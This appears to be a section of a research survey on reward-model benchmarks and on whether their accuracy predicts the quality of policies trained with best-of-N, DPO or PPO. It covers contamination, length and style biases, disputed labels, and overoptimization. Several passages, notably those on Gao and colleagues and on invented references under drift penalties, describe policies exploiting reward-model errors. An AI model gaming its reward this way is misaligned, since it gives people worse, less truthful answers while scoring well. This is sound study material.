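A reward model can also score well on a benchmark by learning patterns that happen to work on its items. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested for this by rewriting RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, then running ten of the top models on the rewritten items. Some rewrites imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. Others are deliberately awkward, such as one that ends each line of the correct Python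 code with the comment "# bad" and each line of the wrong code with "# good".

All ten models lost accuracy, and the harsher rewrites often reduced it to below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one that was originally most accurate no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

Wu and colleagues also found a flaw in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct answer has its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer has its result under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by preferring boxes. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model that relied only on the boxes would have fallen to zero, so much of this model's skill was evidently real, but the original score overstated it.

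Wu and colleagues trained a reward model and report its average drop in each section, along with the drop from paraphrasing alone.

| RewardBench section | Original accuracy (%) | After all rewrites (%) | Drop from paraphrases alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

The last column is probably the better guide to everyday use, since few users put spaces around every comma. The drops in that column are still several times larger than the gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have changed the meaning, so part of the drop may not be due to errors by the reward model.

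Wu and colleagues then trained a second version of the reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. On the original items, it did worse than the standard version in all four sections, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On the rewritten items, it did better in every section except Safety. A developer choosing between the two by their RewardBench scores would have picked the standard version, which was less robust to rewriting.

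### Length and formatting

One such habit is a preference for longer and more elaborately formatted answers. It helps a reward model on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and hurts it on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives the Skywork team's measurements for eight older open models and the leader on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
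|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
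| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 64.8 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Among the eight older models, the three that scored lowest on RewardBench scored highest on the hard comparisons. The other five all scored above 93 on RewardBench but got between 42% and 54% of the hard comparisons right, which is about the same as guessing. The newest model does far better, so a strong bias towards style isn't inevitable in a reward model. However, its developers reported these figures themselves, about nine months after RM-Bench became public.

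Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested for the same bias on RewardBench by splitting its items according to whether the better answer was longer or shorter. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, got 95.1% right when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% and 89.3%, which suggests almost no length bias. Yet on RM-Bench, GRM fell from 86.7% on the easy comparisons to 45.7% on the hard ones, a slightly steeper drop than FsfairX's. One reason may be that RM-Bench changes length and formatting together while keeping the content the same. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on one benchmark and score poorly on another designed to expose the bias.

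Shinoda and colleagues' results also show how an average can hide a bias. They corrected FsfairX's scores with an existing method that estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts that amount.

| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| After length correction | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

A ranking by average score would place the original and corrected versions level, even though the original favours elaborate answers and the corrected version favours plain ones. Training on preference pairs labelled by the original would push the policy towards longer answers, while pairs labelled by the corrected version would push it towards shorter ones. The correction also raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%. A gain of that size could move a model several places without any improvement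 in how accurately it judges content.

Shinoda and colleagues proposed a gentler method, which finds the neurons that respond most strongly to five surface features, such as length and exclamation marks, and holds those neurons at their median values. It avoided most of the loss on easy comparisons but had little effect on hard ones, where GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8.

### Wrong and disputed labels

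Every accuracy score depends on the benchmark's builders having marked the right answers. When they mark a wrong one, a reward model loses the point for judging the item correctly and gains it for making the same mistake. Near the top of the ranking, a few mislabeled items can determine the order. The leader on RewardBench 2 scored 98.4% in the Focus domain, missing 8 of the 495 items. The builders checked their method for producing the wrong answers in this domain rather than each item, so some of those 8 misses could be errors in the labels.

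Systematic errors are more serious than scattered ones, because they favour models that make the same errors. GPT-4o helped to label the factuality domain, and it had also labelled one of the two datasets on which Malik and colleagues trained their reward models. For each of five starting models, training on the GPT-4o-labelled data gave a factuality score 8.5 to 12.9 points higher than training on Skywork's data. The models may simply have learned more about facts from the GPT-4o-labelled dataset, which was larger. Some of the gain could also come from agreeing with GPT-4o's mistakes, although the benchmark's builders reduced that risk by requiring a second judge to agree and by spot-checking the results.

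In the safety domain, people can dispute a label even when it isn't a mistake. Malik and colleagues left out four kinds of request for which there is no settled view of how a model should behave, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as human. The remaining labels still reflect one set of guidelines, so a reward model trained on a more permissive policy would lose points for following that policy.

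### What newer benchmarks fix

Newer benchmarks address part of this criticism. RewardBench 2 uses mostly unreleased prompts, so reward models trained before its release are unlikely to have seen most of them. Malik and colleagues also found no overlap between its prompts and twenty widely used evaluations of language models. They reviewed the items in four of the six domains by hand, which gave them a better chance of catching a formatting flaw like the one in RewardBench's mathematics items.

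The protection weakens with time, because the prompts and answers are now public and later developers can train on them, knowingly or not. The overlap check covered evaluations of trained models, not the datasets used to train reward models. Searching those datasets for shared runs of words would help, but Wang points out that such a search misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. Wang suggests keeping some test sets private, which would prevent direct training on the items. However, a private test of the same size would have the same sampling error, and the top score among many entries would still be inflated.

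Manual checks also vary in what they catch. Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team compared three ways for people to review training pairs, measuring each by the resulting reward model's average benchmark score. Reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had written guidance for each item, search engines and other tools raised it by 3.2 points. The team tested this on training data, but a benchmark item that calls for fact-checking poses the same difficulty for reviewers.

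Using new prompts in a benchmark doesn't stop style from affecting the scores unless the builders also control the style of the answers. Among the eight older models in the RM-Bench table, those with higher scores on RewardBench 2 tended to score lower on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the correct one. The correlation was about −0.8. InternLM2-20B-Reward, for example, scored lowest of the eight on RewardBench 2 and highest on the hard comparisons. However, eight models with overlapping training data are a small sample, and the newest Skywork model doesn't fit the pattern, since it scores highest on both.

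## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained model's performance

A reward model's benchmark score can be free of contamination, style effects and labelling errors and still be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained with that model will perform. The direct test is to use many reward models in the same way, measure the result for each, and check whether their ranking matches the benchmark's. Doing this with training takes a lot of compute because each reward model needs its own run, and the main training studies cover only 7, 9, 10 and 17 reward models. Best-of-N needs no training, so researchers have tested it with more than a hundred reward models.

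Researchers usually report the match as a correlation. Pearson's version measures how closely the results follow a rising straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. If the two quantities are jointly normally distributed, a Pearson correlation $r$ gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two reward models also produces the better result:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

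A correlation of 0.87 gives 84%, 0.6 gives 70%, and 0.3 gives 60%, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

### Best-of-N

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model that has been through only the first stage of post-training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing evaluations of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the researchers graded the answer each one scored highest. Across the reward models, the average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average score on RewardBench 2. The benchmark's builders had checked for overlap with common evaluations, so shared prompts can't explain the correlation.

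Factuality scores were the best single predictor of the average grade. Math scores were a strong predictor for both mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attributed to the seven evaluations not testing those skills directly.

The weak generator contributed to this result. Malik and colleagues also tried the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but rejected them because too many of their answers were right. If 6 of 16 answers are right, a random pick is right 38% of the time and a perfect reward model's pick is always right, a gap of 62 points. If 15 are right, the gap is only 6 points. With the stronger generators, a reward model's results on one evaluation no longer correlated with its results on another, which suggests that the remaining differences were mostly noise. A developer with a strong policy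 would need harder prompts to get the same benefit from a better reward model.

The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality. Malik and colleagues give individual best-of-N results for 17 that they trained, including the three poor ones used as controls. The correlation between these results and RewardBench 2 scores, calculated from the published scores, is 0.91 across all 17 models but 0.65 without the controls. One of the remaining 14 scored 67.1 on the benchmark and picked answers with an average grade of 50.0, while another scored only 55.5 and picked answers averaging 51.5.

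Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar pattern with open reward models and the original RewardBench. For each prompt in MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, they drew 32 answers from Llama 3 Instruct, kept the one the reward model scored highest and had GPT-4o grade it. Answers selected using more accurate reward models generally got higher grades, but grades could differ considerably between reward models of similar accuracy.

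### DPO on labelled pairs

In September 2024, Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models as labellers for DPO, choosing popular ones with high RewardBench scores. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and 1,000 from two sets of exam and mathematics questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The chosen answer was the one a reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. The nine DPO runs therefore differed only in their labels. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine resulting models and three unaltered Llama models.

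LMArena's summary of the same work, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, gives the results alongside each reward model's accuracy on PPE. The 95% intervals for the Arena scores extend about 10 points in each direction.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes, hard prompts (%) | Accuracy on checkable answers (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
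| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 1189 |
| None (the policy before DPO) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 1172 |

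The choice of reward model mattered a good deal. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, so the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. By comparison, the gap between the 8B policy before DPO and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model about nine times its size, was 50 points. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, did not improve the policy.

Frick and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. The two Skywork models scored 93.8 and 92.5 on RewardBench, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 92.0, but all three produced policies that scored slightly below the starting model. OffsetBias scored about 89 on RewardBench and produced a policy that scored 22 points above the starting model.

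PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77. Frick and colleagues tried several ways of scoring a reward model on the human votes, and plain accuracy predicted the outcome best. They also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models that had written the answers, but how closely this ranking agreed with the voters' had almost no correlation with the outcome. A reward model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking on hard prompts but had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs. Errors on single answers can average out over the hundreds of comparisons that involve each language model, but in DPO each error goes into the training data as a wrong label.

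Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores on its weaker categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average scores. For accuracy, using the weaker categories raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. Among the checkable tasks, mathematics was the best single predictor.

The 0.77 correlation is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so the best of them would have a high correlation partly by chance.

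Much of the correlation also depends on the two Athene models, which came first and second. The correlation between accuracy on hard prompts and Arena score, calculated from the table, is 0.71 across all nine reward models but 0.28 without the Athene models. The correlation for accuracy on checkable answers falls from 0.60 to 0.29. Four of PPE's authors helped build Athene, but this can't have swayed the votes because the voters didn't know which policy was which.

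PPE's human-vote test also closely resembles the outcome measure. Both use votes from Chatbot Arena, and most of the training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the benchmark. A reward model that favors long, well-formatted answers, as the voters do, would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer, agreed with 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts. Three of the nine reward models agreed with fewer, including OffsetBias, which was used to train one of the better policies.

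Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Libra*, ran a similar test for difficult mathematics. Their benchmark has 3,740 answers to competition-style problems, all from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Half of the answers are correct, and a reward model must judge each one separately as right or wrong. For each reward model that outputs a score, Zhou and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy.

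Seven reward models then labelled training data for two reasoning policies, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each policy wrote four answers per problem, and each reward model marked them without access to the solution. A preference pair consisted of one answer marked right and one marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested the trained policies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged the scores over 32 attempts per problem.

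They report that accuracy on the benchmark correlated consistently with the results of both policies. The reward models included Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (55.1% accuracy), AceMath-72B-RM (66.6%) and the team's own Libra-RM-32B-MATH (81.7%). Libra-RM-32B-MATH, which reasons before giving a verdict, produced the best policies. It raised the Qwen policy from 55.5% to 57.7% on AIME 2024 and from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025, and the Llama policy from 30.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2025.

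A calculation shows why accuracy could matter so much here. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and a reward model is as likely to misjudge a correct answer as an incorrect one.

| Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Pairs with two right or two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.7% | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| 55.1% | 30% | 20% | 49% |

The less accurate reward model gives the policy three correct labels for every two wrong ones, while the more accurate one gives about twenty correct labels for every wrong one. Real errors were less evenly split between the two labels. Libra-RM-32B-MATH passed 473 wrong answers and failed 208 right ones, so the "chosen" labels would be less reliable than the "rejected" ones.

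This study gives the benchmark an advantage, because in almost two thirds of the benchmark's items the reward model judges answers to the same AIME problems later used to test the policy. The gains are also small. Each edition of AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem.

### PPO

Real reward models differ in many ways at once, and nobody can measure the true quality of an answer directly. Wen and colleagues avoided both problems by building an artificial setting. They collected 112,400 preference pairs and trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the ground-truth reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which produced 90 combinations of a ground-truth model and an imperfect copy.

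All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy. For best-of-N, Wen and colleagues drew 1,280 answers per prompt. For PPO, they trained one policy on each reward model, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured accuracy as how often a reward model agreed with the ground truth on RewardBench's answers, and tested the policies on the same 2,733 prompts.

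Their outcome measure is the normalised drop ratio (NDR), an estimate based on policy regret:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J^*$ is a policy's average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained in the same way on the ground truth. Suppose the starting policy scores 2, training on the ground truth raises it to 6, and training on the imperfect model raises it to 5. The NDR is 3/4, so the policy missed a quarter of the possible gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means training made the policy worse.

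| Link between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Kendall's correlation counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The values here mean that the more accurate reward model had the better outcome in about 83% of comparisons for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by always choosing the most accurate reward model. It counts 1 if that model gives the best policy, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third best, and so on. Picking one of nine at random would average 0.31. Choosing the most accurate model was therefore much better than chance, but for PPO it scored about the same as always getting the second-best policy.

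Reward models with similar accuracy could also produce very different policies. Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy and overoptimization should be related if random noise were the reward model's only flaw, but some of their results did not fit this relationship.

The figure for PPO is uncertain. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same reward models and different penalties for drift. With no penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48 instead of the original 0.61, and they do not explain the difference. Penalties of 0.05 and 0.10 raised it to 0.67 and 0.63, making the overall order more predictable. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 with no penalty to 0.38 at 0.10, which means the most accurate reward model became a worse choice.

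Other work from 2024 found a weaker link for PPO, or none. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models brought gains of up to 5% in mathematics but only marginal gains elsewhere. Malik and colleagues cite that work as consistent with their own PPO runs. In those runs, reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced almost equally good policies, as long as the reward models suited the policy's lineage and training prompts.

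Chen, Zhu and colleagues found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones in training models to give relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. Their policies came from T5, an older family of much smaller models, so the finding is some evidence that higher accuracy can lead to worse policies, but less evidence that it usually does.

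### Which test items predict best

Wen and colleagues also varied the test set to see which kind of accuracy best predicts the outcome. This table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over repeated samples of answers in every row except the first.

| Answers used to measure accuracy | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pairs from the policy's own model, Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
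| Pairs from Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Pairs from Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Newly sampled pairs, for comparison with the next row | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Five answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Testing a reward model on the policy's own answers gave no consistent advantage. Of the four sources in the table, the policy's own answers had the highest correlation for PPO, though by a margin no larger than the variation between samples, and the lowest for best-of-N.

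The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues ranked the answers to each prompt by ground-truth reward and paired answers from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from near the bottom. For PPO, it did so when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They explain this by how far each method moves the policy. PPO pushes the policy towards high-ranking answers, so the reward model needs to tell an excellent answer from a decent one. A benchmark that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's contains few such comparisons.

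The correlation also depended on the type of prompt. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy in the other categories had a correlation of at most 0.34. For PPO, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with the mathematics outcome, lower than that of safety accuracy. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. These results give developers some evidence for reweighting a leaderboard's domains to suit the intended use with best-of-N, but little with PPO.

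Rewording the prompts had a similarly uneven effect. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts while keeping the policy's prompts the same. As that share grew, the correlation weakened steadily for PPO but held up fairly well for best-of-N.

Measuring accuracy on five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. However, ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the number of noisy comparisons was fixed instead, extra answers still helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO. These results give modest support to RewardBench 2's use of four answers per item. For best-of-N, however,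 RewardBench's original pairs predicted better than five new answers did, which suggests that choosing the right pairs can matter more than having many answers.

Calibration was a poor substitute for accuracy. Wen and colleagues checked whether the gaps between a reward model's scores matched its actual chance of being right, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies they should. The correlation between this measure and the outcome was only 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

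### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Use | Reward models | Basis of the benchmark's labels | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113, from poor to leading | Mostly correctness | Seven evaluations | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280 | 10, with different label noise | Another of the ten | Reward from the same model | 0.75 |
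| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 with high RewardBench scores | Human votes and checkable answers | Human votes | 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
| Zhou and colleagues | DPO | 7, from near chance to 82% | Reference answers | AIME problems | Positive for both policies |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | The same 10 | Another of the ten | Reward from the same model | 0.61, or 0.48 in the appendix |

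Much of the disagreement probably comes from the range of reward models compared. Suppose the benchmark score and the outcome follow a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If the correlation over a wide range is $r$, and a narrower selection has only a fraction $u$ of the original spread in benchmark scores, the correlation within that selection is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

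Halving the spread of scores would lower a correlation of 0.87 to 0.66, and quartering the spread would lower it to 0.40. The benchmark would be just as accurate, but at a quarter of the spread, the better-scoring of two reward models would give the better result only 63% of the time, down from 84%. A developer choosing among the top ten on a leaderboard is comparing models with a similarly narrow spread. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart, and the six with scores given in this report lie within five points of one another on RewardBench. A narrow range can bring a correlation close to zero, and with only nine models, chance could then make it negative. The negative correlation for RewardBench is therefore good evidence that its ranking of top models was useless for predicting the trained model's performance in 2024, but weak evidence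 that higher scores lead to worse performance.

The optimizer also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. Wen and colleagues used the same reward models, prompts and starting policy for best-of-N and PPO, and accuracy predicted the outcome less well for PPO. PPO changes the policy, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike those in the accuracy test, whereas best-of-N only selects from answers the policy already gives. In the DPO experiments by Frick and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, the reward model labeled only the starting policy's answers, but training still changed the policy, so this use of DPO lies between best-of-N and PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

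A benchmark also predicts better when its labels and the outcome measure the same thing. PPE's human-vote test used votes to predict votes, and *Libra* used many of the same problems in both its benchmark and its outcome test. RewardBench's labels came from different sources, and its scores did not predict what Arena visitors would prefer. Wen and colleagues had the closest match, since one reward model provided both the correct labels and the final score, on the same prompts. Even so, the correlation for PPO was no higher than about 0.6 without a drift penalty. A real benchmark's labels only approximate the developer's goal, which should weaken the correlation further. The reward models in that test differed by random label flips, which are only one way for reward models to differ. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different amounts of data and tested them with best-of-N,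 the correlation was significantly lower than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Random variation between training runs can also hide a real link. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, and their intervals account for the limited number of votes but not for how much the results might vary if training were repeated with the same labels. When reward models are close in quality, this variation can change how the policies rank.

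## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Accuracy doesn't show which answers a reward model misranks or how far apart its scores are, and both can affect the trained policy. Even if accuracy measured everything that matters about a reward model, chance differences between training runs would still produce different policies.

### If the errors were only noise

Random noise is the simplest kind of error. Wen and colleagues describe it as

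$$r = r^* + z$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $r^*$ is the ground-truth reward and $z$ is noise unrelated to the answer. They assume normal distributions for $r^*$ and $z$, with variances $\sigma_*^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$. A developer who picks the top-scoring answer is then picking partly for quality and partly for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the split. An answer that scores $c$ points above average is, on average, only $s\,c$ points better than average, where

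$$s = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma_*^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

The fraction of an answer's score advantage that reflects better quality is $s$. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, $s$ is 1/2, and an answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 1.5 points better than average.

Accuracy depends on the same two variances. Wen and colleagues wrote the relationship as an integral and solved it numerically. The closed form below is not from their paper, but it follows from a standard result about pairs of normal variables. Take two random answers, and let $D^*$ be the difference between their ground-truth rewards and $D$ the difference between their scores. The variances of these differences are $2\sigma_*^2$ and $2(\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2)$, and their covariance is $2\sigma_*^2$, so their correlation is

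$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_*}{\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}} = \sqrt{s}$$

The reward model orders the pair correctly when $D$ and $D^*$ have the same sign. For normal variables with mean zero, the probability of this is $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Setting it equal to the accuracy $a$ and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The same assumptions predict the result of best-of-N. With a perfect reward model, the chosen answer's true reward is on average $m_N\sigma_*$ above the mean, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. With a noisy model, the chosen answer's score is on average $m_N\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\sigma_z^2}$ above the mean, but only a share $s$ of that is true reward. The gain is therefore $\sqrt{s}\,m_N\sigma_*$, which is a fraction $\sqrt{s}$ of the perfect model's gain for any N.

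| Accuracy | Share of the score advantage that is real | Share of the possible best-of-N gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If reward models' errors were only noise, two models with the same accuracy on the policy's answers would give the same average result under best-of-N, and selection would not make the answers worse, however large N was.

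Real reward models depart from this, as the outliers in Wen and colleagues' best-of-N results show. When they used the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the ground truth, its score hardly fell as selection using the other models' scores became stronger. When they used the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the ground-truth score fell noticeably for nearly all the other models, including some with similar accuracy. The flips were random, but a reward model generalizes from its training labels, so its errors on new answers may not be random.

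### Errors that grow under optimization

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise can slow the rise in ground-truth reward but can't reverse it. A fall requires another kind of error, which they illustrate with length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to reward length. Its scores will be accurate for answers like those in the data. But training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the data, where the score keeps rising even though extra length no longer helps.

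Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of overoptimization in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimized a policy against each one. The ground-truth reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

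The curves had a regular shape. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in ground-truth reward was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For PPO the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held. They note that the PPO formula probably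 fails very close to the starting policy.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so quality fell more slowly. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons also gave a substantial improvement, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. The result counts in favour of benchmarks, but their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same labeller. Models on a public leaderboard differ in both respects, so two of them can reach the same accuracy with quite different mistakes. Accuracy also ignores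 the size of the score gaps, which the loss takes into account.

### Why a low average error is not enough

An accuracy test weights each mistake by how often the answers involved appear in the test, but optimization changes how often a policy produces them. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the policy's answers contains invented references, and a reward model's only mistake is to score these answers above all others. About 0.2% of random pairs of the policy's answers contain exactly one such answer, so the reward model's accuracy on these pairs is at least 99.8%.

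An answer with invented references wins about 1.6% of the time under best-of-16 and 63% of the time under best-of-1,000, because that is how often at least one such answer appears among the samples. A second reward model could have the same accuracy but make its mistakes on pairs of almost equal quality, and the answers it picks would be nearly as good as those a perfect model picks.

The effect can be larger in reinforcement learning because the policy can learn to produce the overrated answers. The best policy under a drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. If answers with invented references score 1 point above the rest, and the rest score about the same as each other, the share of the final policy's answers with invented references depends heavily on the penalty.

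| Penalty strength | Share of answers with invented references |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and others, 2024), a theoretical paper that Wen and colleagues cite, argues that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret in the policy trained on it. The error can be low on average over the starting policy's answers, but regret depends on the error over the trained policy's answers. A guarantee would need either a bound on the worst errors or a limit on how far the policy can move towards them.

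A drift penalty provides such a limit, but it also holds back real improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early. It didn't raise the ground-truth reward a policy reached at a given distance from the start, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Another defence is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula for PPO implies that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final ground-truth reward. Here $\beta$ is again the coefficient from the overoptimization curve, so new rounds repair the errors that grow with distance but not those due to plain noise.

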